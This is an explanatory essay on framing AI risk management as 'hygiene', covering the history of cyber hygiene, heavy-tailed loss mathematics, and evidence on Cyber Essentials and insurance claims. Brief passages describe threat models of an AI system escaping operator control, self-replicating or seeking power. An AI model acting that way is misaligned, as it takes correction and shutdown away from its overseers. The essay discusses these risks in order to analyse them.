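# Hygiene as a model for AI risk management, and its fit for rare, severe failures

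## What does it mean to treat AI risk management as hygiene?

AI risk management means finding out how AI systems could cause harm and making that harm less likely or less serious. The companies that build AI do it, and so do the businesses, hospitals and public offices that use AI. Some insurers, officials and security writers describe this work as a kind of hygiene, meaning a set of basic habits that every organisation should keep up, like washing one's hands. This hygiene framing came to AI from computer security, where people have talked of "cyber hygiene" since at least 2000. Computer security took the idea from medicine.

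Hygiene is an appealing model because its habits take little effort and people can keep them without understanding the science behind them. But governments and AI researchers also worry about failures that would happen rarely, or only once, and do enormous damage, such as operators losing control of an AI system or a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Hygiene is known for working against common problems such as infections and computer viruses, and it is much less clear how well it suits rare, severe ones.

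### What makes a practice hygiene

A hygiene practice is a standard precaution that everyone takes repeatedly and with little effort, and that inspectors judge mainly by whether people did it. Handwashing in a hospital meets all these criteria. All staff, from porters to surgeons, get the same instructions and have the same duty to wash. A wash takes under a minute, and nurses do it many times in a shift. Auditors assess a ward by counting washes rather than by working out which wash stopped which infection. Software updating is much the same. The maker finds a flaw and publishes a correction, every user installs the same one, and another arrives the next month. Anyone can check the version number to see whether a user is up to date.

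In the Center for Internet Security's 2020 post *Cleaning Up a Definition of Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency analyst, said handwashing and toothbrushing are valuable because they turn specialised knowledge, such as how a disease spreads, into something a person can do. He wanted security measures of the same kind. They should be specific, organisations should be able to start on them without expert knowledge or an elaborate risk assessment, and someone should be able to state their effect on attacks.

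That last condition is important. The auditor can judge a ward by counting washes only because doctors already know, from many earlier cases, that washing prevents infection. Without that knowledge, the count would not be evidence that the ward was preventing infections.

Other safety work, such as writing a safety case, can't be completed by copying what others recently did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, defines a safety case as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that justify the safety of a system. Whoever writes one has to explain why a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, and a reader may find the explanation wrong.

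### From the washbasin to the network

Security writers often introduce the idea of hygiene with Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century Hungarian doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. Few of them took him seriously. DCAF's *Staying Safe Online* (2023), a guidebook for organisations, uses his example to argue that security hygiene "is just like hand washing".

CyberSecurity Forum's *What is cyber hygiene?* credits the phrase "cyber hygiene" to Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. Cerf gave evidence to the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress on 23 February 2000, just after attackers had knocked well-known websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In *Statement of Dr. Vinton G. Cerf*, Cerf (2000) speaks of "what I refer to as good cyber hygiene". The wording suggests the expression was his own, though it can't show that nobody had used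 it before him.

Cerf judged the internet itself to be mostly secure. He told the committee that most of the vulnerabilities came from companies, governments, universities and individuals who used it carelessly and gave too little thought to the community they were part of. So hygiene was from the start a duty users owed to each other as well as to themselves. Cerf used the word hygiene only for everyday carelessness. For a coordinated attack on critical American infrastructure, he instead prescribed joint work by government and industry, with shared information, early warning and a way of responding to incidents. The trade association he represented also wanted emergency services to learn how to limit the effects of catastrophic events.

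Governments were already running hygiene programmes when ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published its *Review of Cyber Hygiene practices* in 2016. The review described good hygiene as "simple daily routines, good behaviours and occasional check ups". It found that only Belgium, France and the United Kingdom had programmes developed enough to give businesses specific advice. The British programme, Cyber Essentials, also issues certificates. ENISA interviewed small and medium British firms as well. None of them recognised the term "cyber hygiene" until the interviewer explained it, and every firm that had a programme had adopted it because a law or a contract required one. A handful of interviews in one country is weak evidence about businesses in general, but it fits the definition, because these firms followed their programmes in order to show that they had met a requirement.

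ENISA also criticised the three European programmes for giving owners little or no help in assessing their own risks or finding the assets whose loss would hurt most. It warned that this omission pushes everyone into the same measures, whatever they have to protect. That may be unavoidable with a standard list. Sager counted the absence of a complex risk assessment as an advantage, because overwhelmed organisations could at least get started.

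The word "hygiene" has since entered European law through the European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022, which sets security duties for organisations in important sectors, such as energy, health and finance. *Security Hygiene Practices*, a compliance guide from the security vendor Tenable, locates the hygiene duty in Article 21(2)(g), under the words "basic cyber hygiene practices and cybersecurity training". The article doesn't specify those practices, but the directive's preamble gives two different lists. Recital 49 describes a "common baseline set of practices" that includes updates, password changes, control over new installations, few administrator accounts, and backups. Recital 89 adds network segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder can't move freely through it, and "zero-trust principles", under which the network trusts no user or device by default. Changing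 a password takes a minute, but rebuilding a company's network on zero-trust principles can take years, so calling both "basic" stretches the idea of hygiene well beyond simple habits like handwashing.

Researchers have noticed that the term "cyber hygiene" is used loosely. In *Cyber hygiene*, Vishwanath, Neo and colleagues (2020) wrote that policy makers and experts kept calling for it while "no one really knows what it means", and set out to build their own measure. *Cyber hygiene practices*, a literature review, also reports little agreement on which practices count.

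NIS2 preserves Cerf's division of labour. It treats "large-scale" incidents separately, defining them as those that exceed a member state's capacity to respond or seriously affect at least two member states, and gives them their own network of national crisis authorities. European legislators evidently did not expect the hygiene duty to be enough on its own.

### "AI hygiene" in use

The plainest example of the hygiene framing for AI comes from CFC, an insurer that sells cover against AI risks. In *6 AI hygiene habits for modern businesses*, Mullan (2025) lists what CFC's head of data and AI likes to see in a customer. The business should know which AI tools its staff use, block sensitive data from leaving in prompts (the text people type into an AI system), and pay for business versions of AI tools instead of relying on free ones. It should also give staff clear rules and training under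 a governance committee, secure any chatbot the public can reach, and keep up with the law.

These habits are sensible, and they respond to concrete harms: leaked source code, trouble with regulators, and a break-in through a badly secured chatbot. Mullan acknowledges that they help a business to "tick the right boxes for insurers" and don't replace insurance. An insurer has its own reasons for adding that, but the description is fair, because hygiene makes claims less likely while somebody else carries the losses that remain.

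British ministers have applied the older term, "cyber hygiene", to AI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at cyber attacks, and a week later the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to the country's business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) reported an estimate by the government's AI Security Institute that the capabilities of the leading models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight. They advised businesses to take "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". The ministers wrote that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software. Fixing such a weakness also stops an AI system from breaking in through it.

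Other authorities gave similar advice that spring and summer. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from the Australian member of an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, urged leaders to strengthen "foundational security practices", because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack through it. In May 2026 the FCA, which regulates British financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They warned firms that had neglected the fundamentals, and said firms should also be able to contain an attack and recover from it quickly. All of this advice is about people who use AI to attack organisations, which is a different problem from an AI system that goes wrong by itself.

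Lisa Thee, a commissioner with the Global Council for Responsible AI, comes closer to that problem in *Be a good AI ancestor*, published by Help Net Security in October 2026 with the subtitle "Cybersecurity already gave us the playbook". She holds that standard security practices remain essential for AI, including giving each user or program only the access it needs, fixing known flaws and preparing for incidents. But she adds that as systems become more autonomous, an organisation also has to ask whether their *intended* capabilities could lead to unacceptable outcomes. An update cannot remove that risk, because nothing in the system is broken. Thee proposes setting red lines for autonomous systems, testing them and making companies prove that they comply, which goes somewhat beyond habits.

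The research paper *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) makes a similar comparison, likening the safe operation of AI to a driver's duty to obey traffic rules. It applies the comparison to two very different concerns. The first is that users trust AI systems too much, for which the paper recommends education about the systems' limits. The second is that a highly autonomous system might get out of control, or persistently seek power to reach its assigned goal. The paper calls the risk of losing control speculative, and asks operators to evaluate carefully whether they could keep control before they grant more autonomy. The driving comparison fits teaching users not to over-trust a chatbot much better than it fits deciding whether one could still stop a system more capable than any before it.

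Few officials or researchers seem to apply the word "hygiene" to catastrophic AI risk. People who use it are mostly talking about data leaks, compliance and hacking.

### Two claims under one word

The hygiene framing conflates the narrow claim that basic practices are worth doing with the broad claim that AI risk as a whole is the kind of risk such practices manage.

Hardly anyone disputes the narrow claim or states the broad one outright. The Center for Internet Security promises "significant value – but not a complete cure" in its guidance, and Mullan never mentions catastrophe, so it would be unfair to attribute to either the view that hygiene will prevent one. Instead, the broad claim is implied. If a company's programme for managing AI risk consists of hygiene, and the company completes the programme, its directors may reasonably suppose that they have managed AI risk. Whether people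 actually draw that conclusion is a question about behaviour, which the definition can't settle.

Evidence for the narrow claim does not support the broad one. Brushing one's teeth is well worth doing, for example, but it does not prevent a broken jaw. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and reject the narrow claim because the broad one fails. Even if no checklist would stop a runaway AI system, that is no reason to skip software updates.

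### Rare, severe failures

The broad claim is hardest to defend for rare, severe failures. These don't happen often enough for anyone to learn from repetition, and each does so much harm that it matters more than many ordinary failures.

One example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists unauthorised self-replication among the red lines that AI systems must not cross. Switching off one machine achieves little if the system has copied itself to others.

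Misuse that causes mass casualties is different, because the AI system may do exactly what its user asks. The World Economic Forum puts help with weapons of mass destruction on the same list. The harm comes from a person's intention, and one person with that intention is enough to cause it.

In the last example, thousands of organisations may run copies of one model, so any flaw in the model is in every copy. Harm can follow without a rebellious system or a malicious user. Human clerks tend to make different mistakes on different days, but copies of a model given the same misleading input are likely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a weakness. Unlike a cascade, it doesn't have to spread from one system to the next.

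An initiating event is the first fault or attack from which a larger failure can grow, and a barrier is anything that stops the growth after it has begun. In an office, the initiating event might be an employee opening an infected attachment, and a divided network is a barrier because it keeps the intruder away from the payroll. For a biological weapon, the initiating event might be a request to a model for help with a dangerous virus. The model's refusal is a barrier, and so is a laboratory supplier who asks questions before shipping the materials.

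Much of the disagreement about hygiene is over how the worst AI failures relate to everyday ones. If both start from the same initiating events, habits that prevent those events reduce both, and the broad claim is reasonably well supported. If the worst failures start in some other way, or if their severity depends on barriers that routine practices don't affect, a company could keep excellent hygiene for years and be no safer from them.

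Hygiene lists do contain some barriers. ENISA's *Cyber Hygiene in the Health Sector* (2025), a booklet for hospitals and clinics, tells them to keep at least one backup offline or otherwise safe from ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. The booklet claims only that simple measures can prevent the vast majority of *common* attacks. It also lists "Plan for the worst-case scenario" between knowing whom to contact in an incident and running vulnerability scans. An inspector can check that a hospital has such a plan, but finding out whether it would work would take much more than an inspection.

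## How can a practice stop most failures and leave most of the expected harm?

A company with good hygiene can stop nearly all its failures and still face most of the harm it faced before. That happens when a few very large failures cause most of the harm and the company's practices stop only the small ones. How much harm is left depends on how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger.

### Frequency and severity

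The expected harm per year is the average number of failures in a year multiplied by the average harm each one does:

expected harm per year = frequency × mean severity

A company with 100 incidents a year, costing £20,000 each on average, can expect to lose £2 million a year. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) defines the risk of power cuts the same way, as probability times cost.

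Someone who worries about rare, severe failures may care less about the average year than about the chance of a disaster. They can choose a size that counts as a disaster and use a second formula:

disasters per year = frequency × chance that a failure exceeds the chosen size

Suppose one incident in 10,000 costs more than £100 million. A company with 100 incidents a year would have such a disaster about once a century. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one disaster in T years is 1 − e^(−rT), where r is the number of disasters per year. Over 30 years, the chance is about 26%.

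Cutting the frequency of failures lowers both results, as long as the remaining failures are no worse on average than before. If they are worse, hygiene can help less than expected.

### When a few failures do most of the harm

The usual mathematical description of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, named after Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe how unevenly people share wealth. If m is the smallest harm under consideration, the chance that a failure does more harm than x is

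P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Here α is the tail exponent. Failures at least twice as large are half as common when α is 1 and a quarter as common when α is 2.

For α above 1 the mean harm is αm/(α − 1), and a short calculation shows how much of the total comes from the largest failures. The failures above any size x also follow a Pareto distribution, with the same α but with x as the minimum, so their mean is x/m times the overall mean. They make up a fraction p = (m/x)^α of all failures, which means that x/m = p^(−1/α). Multiplying the fraction by the relative mean gives

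share of harm from the largest fraction p = p × p^(−1/α) = p^(1 − 1/α)

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of the mathematics, uses the same formula to describe wealth. If α is 1.1, the richest fifth of the population owns about 86% of the wealth.

The table applies these formulas to an imaginary company that has 100 incidents a year, none of them costing less than £10,000.

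| | α = 1.1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm per incident | £110,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected harm per year | £11 million | £2 million |
| Share of harm from the largest 1% | 66% | 10% |
| Expected harm per year after stopping the smallest 99% | £7.2 million | £0.2 million |
| Average wait for an incident above £100 million | 250 years | 1 million years |

Suppose the company's hygiene stops only the smallest 99% of incidents. Incidents fall from 100 a year to one in both columns, so an auditor who counted them would record the same 99% improvement. But the hygiene removes 90% of the expected harm with α = 2 and only about 34% with α = 1.1. The wait for a £100 million disaster is unchanged in both columns, because the practice never stops an incident of that size.

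Staff would have trouble noticing the difference from experience. With α = 1.1, the mean incident costs £110,000, but half cost less than £19,000, so the incidents people remember from an ordinary month are a poor guide to the expected loss.

The example is close to the worst case for hygiene. No real practice separates small failures from large ones this cleanly, and most would stop a few of the large incidents too.

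### When there is no average to reduce

When α is 1 or less, the mean of a Pareto distribution is infinite. Incidents can be grouped by cost into bands, from £10,000 to £20,000, from £20,000 to £40,000, and so on. If α is exactly 1, each band has half as many incidents as the one below it, but they cost twice as much on average. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the expected harm, and since the bands go on for ever, the sum has no limit. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the one below it.

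A company can always calculate the average of its past losses, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average can vary enormously from one sample to the next. It may stay low for many years until a single loss multiplies it.

Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that these models often fit the data better, even though real losses can't be infinite because there is only so much money to lose. They cite estimates of α of about 0.7 for some windstorm losses and 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

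One way around the problem is to use the formula for disasters per year, which still works because it depends only on the chance that a failure exceeds a given size, not on the mean harm. With α = 0.7, for example, about 0.8% of failures do more than 1,000 times the minimum harm.

The alternative is to cap the harm at some maximum, as insurers do when they limit what they will pay. The mean is then finite, but it depends heavily on the cap. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated the expected yearly loss from nuclear accidents at about 1.5 billion dollars, assuming that no accident could cost more than the 2011 Fukushima disaster. With a maximum ten times as high, the estimate rose to 5.5 billion. A capped average therefore partly reflects its author's view of the worst case, and Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can mislead.

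### Three effects a practice can have

In the best case for hygiene, a practice prevents the same proportion of small and large failures. Suppose a company blocks a type of email attachment that attackers use for both minor and major break-ins. If this prevents 70% of initiating events, and those events would have had the same distribution of sizes as the rest, disasters will also fall by about 70%. The imaginary company with α = 1.1 would then wait about 840 years for a £100 million incident, instead of about 250.

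This works for any α, even when the mean is infinite, so a heavy tail alone is not a reason to dismiss hygiene. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2013) reports a similar case in nuclear power, where incidents fell by roughly 70% after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with no significant change in the relative frequency of large and small losses.

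A practice may instead stop only the small failures. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated thousands of wildfires under the same natural conditions, varying only how hard people fought them. Crews can easily put out a mild fire but can't stop a sufficiently intense one. When the simulated crews fought every fire as hard as possible, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought them.

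The total burned area still fell, so the firefighting did some good. Large fires dominated that total because the crews had stopped most of the others. Similarly, a company whose average incident becomes more expensive after a hygiene campaign isn't necessarily worse off. With α = 1.1, stopping the smallest 99% of incidents raises the average cost of an incident from £110,000 to £7.2 million, even though the expected yearly harm falls.

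Kreider and colleagues also simulated crews who fought the more intense fires harder than the mild ones, within the limits of what crews can do. This strategy spread the burned area more evenly across fires than any other, including fighting none of them.

The worst possibility is that a practice prevents small failures and makes large ones likelier. This can happen if small failures release a pressure that otherwise builds up. When crews put out forest fires, for example, the unburned wood remains as fuel for later ones. (The simulation just described kept fuel the same in the fires it compared, so this does not explain the 91%.)

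Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, studied such a build-up in a sandpile model, where grains of sand represent load on a network such as a power grid. Grains land one at a time on points in the network. A point with too many grains topples and sends one to each of its three neighbours, which may topple in turn. Each moving grain has a small chance of disappearing. The researchers controlled the share of new grains that landed on a full point and set off a cascade. When they reduced this share to 5%, cascades became rarer but the tail became heavier. Raising it to 99% caused many more small cascades and fewer very large ones.

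They could not change the average number of topplings per grain, because in the long run as much sand must leave the network as enters it. If each moving grain has a 5% chance of disappearing, one toppling removes 0.15 grains on average, so it takes about 6.7 topplings to remove each new grain. If only one grain in 20 starts a cascade, the average cascade must have about 133 topplings.

Dobson and colleagues describe a similar result in a simulated power grid, where demand kept growing and engineers strengthened the lines involved in each blackout. The researchers suppressed some line failures whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded. Small blackouts became rarer, but once the grid had adjusted, large ones were more common than before, probably because small blackouts had been prompting upgrades. Outside simulations, Wheatley and colleagues found that nuclear accidents after about 1980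 had a much lower median cost but a heavier tail.

Preventing small failures can backfire, but the evidence does not show that it usually does. Newman, Carreras and colleagues report in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* that efforts to prevent blackouts can reduce blackouts of all sizes in proportion, and that they make large ones more frequent only in some cases. Fire researchers also disagree about whether suppression causes large fires in real forests. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* cites work by Moritz, who concluded that it does not in the long term.

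It also matters whether a practice removes the pressure or only delays its release. In *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model*, de Jongh, Járai and colleagues (2026) let a controller remove grains from the pile before each new one lands, with a penalty for each removal. They proved that on a line of 99 points, removing grains is worthwhile as long as the penalty per removal is less than 1,250 topplings. Their proofs concern the average avalanche, so they don't show what happens to the very largest.

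Most items on a hygiene list seem closer to removing grains than to steering them. A software update permanently fixes a flaw, and there is little reason to think it will cause trouble later. A rule that led staff to hide small mistakes would be more worrying, because nobody could fix the causes.

### How a small failure becomes a large one

Sornette and colleagues proposed a simple model of cascading failures that shows why it matters where a practice acts. An initiating event does an amount of damage S₀. With probability β the failure gets past the next barrier, and otherwise it stops. Each further step does Λ times as much damage as the step before. If Λ is a fixed number greater than 1, the tail exponent follows in four steps:

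1. The chance that a failure goes on for at least n steps is βⁿ.
2. The damage at step n is S₀Λⁿ. In a long cascade the total damage is a nearly constant multiple of this, which does not affect the exponent, so S₀Λⁿ can stand for the size of the failure.
3. To reach size s, a failure therefore needs n = ln(s/S₀) / ln Λ steps.
4. Putting this n into βⁿ gives P(S ≥ s) = (S₀/s)^α, with α = −ln β / ln Λ.

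The minus sign makes α positive, since β is less than 1 and has a negative logarithm. The result is a Pareto tail, because damage grows by multiplication while the chance of stopping stays constant. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* offers this combination as a possible explanation for the distribution of city sizes and incomes.

When Λ = 2.7 and half of all failures get past each barrier (β = 0.5), α is about 0.7 and the mean is infinite. If better barriers lower β to 0.25, α rises to about 1.4 and the mean becomes finite. Each extra step is β times as likely as the one before and does Λ times as much damage, so it contributes βΛ times as much to the expected harm. This factor is 1.35 when β = 0.5, so later steps contribute more and more, but it falls to about 0.68 when β = 0.25, so they contribute less and less.

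α does not depend on the number of initiating events. Preventing 70% of them means 70% fewer disasters, but the remaining events are as likely to grow as before. Barriers have a much larger effect on the biggest failures, because a big failure has to get past many of them. By its tenth step, a failure is doing more than 20,000 times the initial damage. Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the share of initiating events that get that far from about one in 1,000 to about one in a million, whereas halving the number of initiating events would only halve the number of these disasters.

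Limiting the damage at each step also helps. Reducing Λ from 2.7 to about 1.64 raises α from 0.7 to 1.4, just as halving β does. If Λ falls below 1, each step does less damage than the last, and the total has a fixed maximum.

Items on the same hygiene list can therefore have very different effects. Updates and staff training mostly prevent initiating events. Dividing a network strengthens the barriers, which lowers β. An offline backup probably acts on Λ, since it reduces the damage from a successful ransomware attack.

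The values 0.5 and 2.7 are used only to keep the arithmetic simple. When Sornette and colleagues fitted the model to records of nuclear losses, they got β of about 0.95 and Λ of about 1.10, whereas the industry's safety analyses implied 0.90 and 1.05. These small differences produce tail exponents of about 0.5 for the loss records and 2.2 for the safety analyses. Slightly optimistic assumptions about the barriers can therefore make an extreme risk look manageable. The researchers caution that their database was not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

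### What the cascade model leaves out

The model treats all barriers as equally strong and independent. A common-cause failure can disable several barriers together, and multiplying their failure probabilities then makes the system look far safer than it is. Ten independent barriers that each fail half the time would let through one failure in 1,024. If all ten depend on the same AI model, and one mistake by that model defeats them all, they may be hardly better than one barrier.

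It also assumes that every failure starts with the same small damage, S₀. A flaw in software that thousands of organisations use can do great harm at the first step, before any barrier can work. In that case, preventing the initiating event may be the only protection, which favours hygiene.

The model also leaves out history. Pressure never builds up, and nobody relaxes after a quiet year or repairs anything after a bad one, so the model cannot represent cases where preventing small failures leads to larger ones.

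Real cascades are also limited by how much there is to damage. Dobson and colleagues describe a different model, in which each failed component causes a certain average number of further failures. When that average is close to 1, the sizes of cascades follow a power law (a Pareto-like tail) up to a cut-off, beyond which larger cascades quickly become very rare. Better barriers reduce the average, which lowers the cut-off but doesn't change the exponent. By their formula, reducing the average from 0.99 to 0.9 lowers the cut-off from about 20,000 failures to about 190. As in the simpler model, stopping failures from spreading prevents the largest cascades.

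Some cascades may have no Pareto tail. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) cites studies in which blackouts were either very small or very large, with little in between. Its own simulations produced that pattern under some conditions when all overloaded lines failed at once. When the lines failed one at a time, blackout sizes approximately followed a power law. In a system where failures are either very small or very large, a long record of small failures would not show how large the next one could be.

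Even where a power law seems to fit, other distributions may fit about as well. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* omits blackouts from its examples because the evidence was too weak, although Dobson and colleagues list approximate power laws in blackout data from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. Estimating α is harder for a single organisation, because the estimate depends on its largest losses and it may have had only a few.

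## What does basic cyber hygiene prevent, and what gets past it?

Much of the evidence on cyber hygiene concerns Cyber Essentials, the British certification scheme. It asks an organisation to have five controls in place:

- **Firewalls** block unauthorised connections between the organisation's network and the internet.
- **Secure configuration** means changing default passwords and switching off services that nobody needs.
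- **User access control** gives each person an account with only the access their work requires.
- **Malware protection** stops known malicious programs from running.
- **Security update management** means using software that its maker still supports, and installing the maker's fixes, or patches.

An organisation gets the ordinary Cyber Essentials certificate by assessing itself and having someone at board level sign the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires an outside assessor to test a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

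In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recalls that the scheme grew out of break-ins that government specialists had investigated at several large organisations. The attackers were capable but their methods were not advanced, and one or more of these five controls would have stopped them from getting further. So hygiene can work against skilled attackers too, since they have no reason to use a rare and expensive technique where an old flaw will let them in.

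### How 69% became 99%

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) tested the five controls on paper, using 200 flaws drawn at random from a public catalogue of 10,488 and interviews with four small and medium firms about their networks: a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel business. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would protect these firms from an attacker using each flaw.

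Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69%), partly mitigated 40 (29%) and did nothing about the other two. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would stay vulnerable until the product's maker released a patch, however good the firm's habits were. The last two flaws were permanent faults, and the only remedy was to replace the product.

Official documents usually give a different number. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same research, reported that the controls mitigated "more than 99%" of the vulnerabilities in the firms interviewed. That figure counts partly mitigated flaws as mitigated. Even so, it is hard to reproduce, because full and partial mitigation together cover 98.5% of the 137 flaws and 96% of all 200. The researchers may have counted a flaw once for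 every firm it affected, which would explain the difference.

The British technology department, DSIT, repeated the number in its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which credits the controls with mitigating 99% of the 200 vulnerabilities. The controls fully mitigated only 131 of them, or about 66%. The evaluation also gives the 69% and 29% from the later paper, but its summary uses only the 99%. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, now says that the scheme "helps protect against almost all cyber threats", although DSIT's evaluation warns that it does not address advanced, targeted attacks.

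Even the 69% figure is a share of flaws, not of attacks. Such and colleagues considered only attacks over the internet that use widely available tools. They left out targeted attacks, malicious insiders and phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. They also assumed that firms followed the guidelines almost perfectly and installed every patch on time. They picked flaws at random, although attackers don't choose them that way. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, point out that attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws, and expect the controls to perform far below 98.5% in practice.

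*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) analyses 45 real breaches, using incident reports from a company that manages security for others. It maps each breach as a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events combined to cause it, and marks the points where a control could have blocked the attacker. For the opening phase of each attack, the five Cyber Essentials controls were enough by themselves in 17 of the 45 cases. For just the earliest steps of that phase, they were enough in 25. Nearly all the other cases needed the five controls together with something outside the scheme, such as monitoring, staff education or backups.

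These numbers are biased in both directions. The sample includes only 45 breaches and no attacks that hygiene stopped, so it makes the controls look weaker than they are. But the researchers knew each attacker's route when they decided where a control would have helped, which makes the controls look stronger. The pattern is probably more reliable than the totals. Basic controls did best at the start of an attack, and stopping an attacker who had got further in usually required other measures.

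### What the insurance figures show

The government's favourite evidence comes from insurance. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* reported that small and medium firms certified under Cyber Essentials were 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. A year later the figure was 80% fewer claims, and by October 2024 it was 92%. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said of the scheme's benefits, "We can now prove that it does". A press release of February 2026, *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, also presents the 92% as "proving it works".

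It doesn't prove that, because firms choose whether to get certified. DSIT acknowledges that firms that do so may already be more inclined towards security, and those it surveyed thought they would probably have adopted the controls anyway. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

The insurance may also bias the 92% figure, which comes from the company that provides the free cover bundled with certification. Eligible firms with a turnover below £20 million get this cover whether or not they are worried about attacks, while a firm that buys a policy may do so because it expects to be attacked. If the comparison group contains many such buyers, certified firms will look safer than they are.

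However, 35% of certified organisations in DSIT's survey said they first joined mainly because government contracts required it. A firm that certifies to win a contract is not obviously more careful than its competitors, so selection may explain less of the gap than one would think. The scheme probably reduces claims, but nobody knows by how much. Offering free certification to randomly chosen firms would be a good way to find out.

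The 92% is also a share of the number of claims, so much of the expected loss could remain if the other 8% include the largest ones.

### Having a control and using it well

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers, 11 of them from industry. The strongest results were for reducing the attack surface, which is everything an outsider can reach and try to break into. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, firms that hardened their systems, for example by closing off unneeded services, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure for the next best of the eleven controls in that study was 2.92.

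Fast patching ranked second in the review. One insurer found that firms running software that was no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim.

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. In a study of Microsoft accounts, it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Yet it ranked last among Marsh's eleven controls, with a score of 1.44.

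Both results could be right. Microsoft counted accounts, whereas Marsh counted organisations, and an attacker needs only one account that the organisation forgot to protect. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may have introduced the control patchily, and that Marsh's customers may be larger firms with more resourceful attackers. A study of Google accounts fits the second explanation. Asking for confirmation on a device prevented 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted attacks, so targeted attacks got through four times as often.

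Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. This is awkward for hygiene, because inspectors mostly check whether people took a measure. In one study, for example, organisations with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than those without. Organisations that were able to recover did pay less often, in 65% of incidents compared with 84%. The reviewers admit that this finding is close to a tautology, but it distinguishes having backups from being able to recover with them.

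Most of this evidence is correlational. Careful firms tend to do many things well, so a practice can appear to prevent claims only because careful firms have adopted it. The evidence for staff training can mislead in this way. Firms in the Marsh data that trained their staff were 1.76 times less likely to make a claim, which puts training ahead of multi-factor authentication. Badva and colleagues also thought education could have helped in 23 of the 45 breaches they studied.

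In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most employees barely looked at the training material that appeared when they clicked a phishing link.

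The trial covered one employer and measured clicks, not break-ins. But because it was randomised, it is much stronger evidence than a comparison between firms that chose to train their staff and firms that did not. Annual training is about as clear an example of a hygiene practice as there is, yet an organisation could have perfect attendance and get almost no benefit from it.

### Fewer claims, larger losses

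If hygiene mostly stops small failures, insurers should see fewer claims and a higher average cost per claim. The insurer Chubb saw this among its largest American customers, those with revenue of at least $1 billion. Insurance Journal reported that they made about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, down from about 15 in 2024, while the average claim rose from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The total cost per 100 policies therefore rose by about a third, from about $33 million to $44 million.

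Losing the small claims can't explain all of the increase in the average claim. Even if the five missing claims would have cost nothing, the average of the remaining ten would be $3.3 million, not $4.4 million, so expensive claims must also have become more common or more expensive. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) attributes the increase partly to interrupted business and partly to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. The cost of a lawsuit depends more on lawyers and courts than on whether the firm kept its software up to date.

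Other insurers had different results in the same year. The last column of the table shows the change in the number of claims multiplied by the change in their average cost.

| Insurer and customers | Claims per policy, 2024 to 2025 | Average claim | Cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb, large US firms | down 33% | up 100% | up 33% |
| Chubb, mid-sized US firms | down slightly | up 23% | roughly level |
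| Chubb, small US firms | roughly level | down 34% | down 34% |
| Coalition, all customers | up 3% | down 19% | down 17% |
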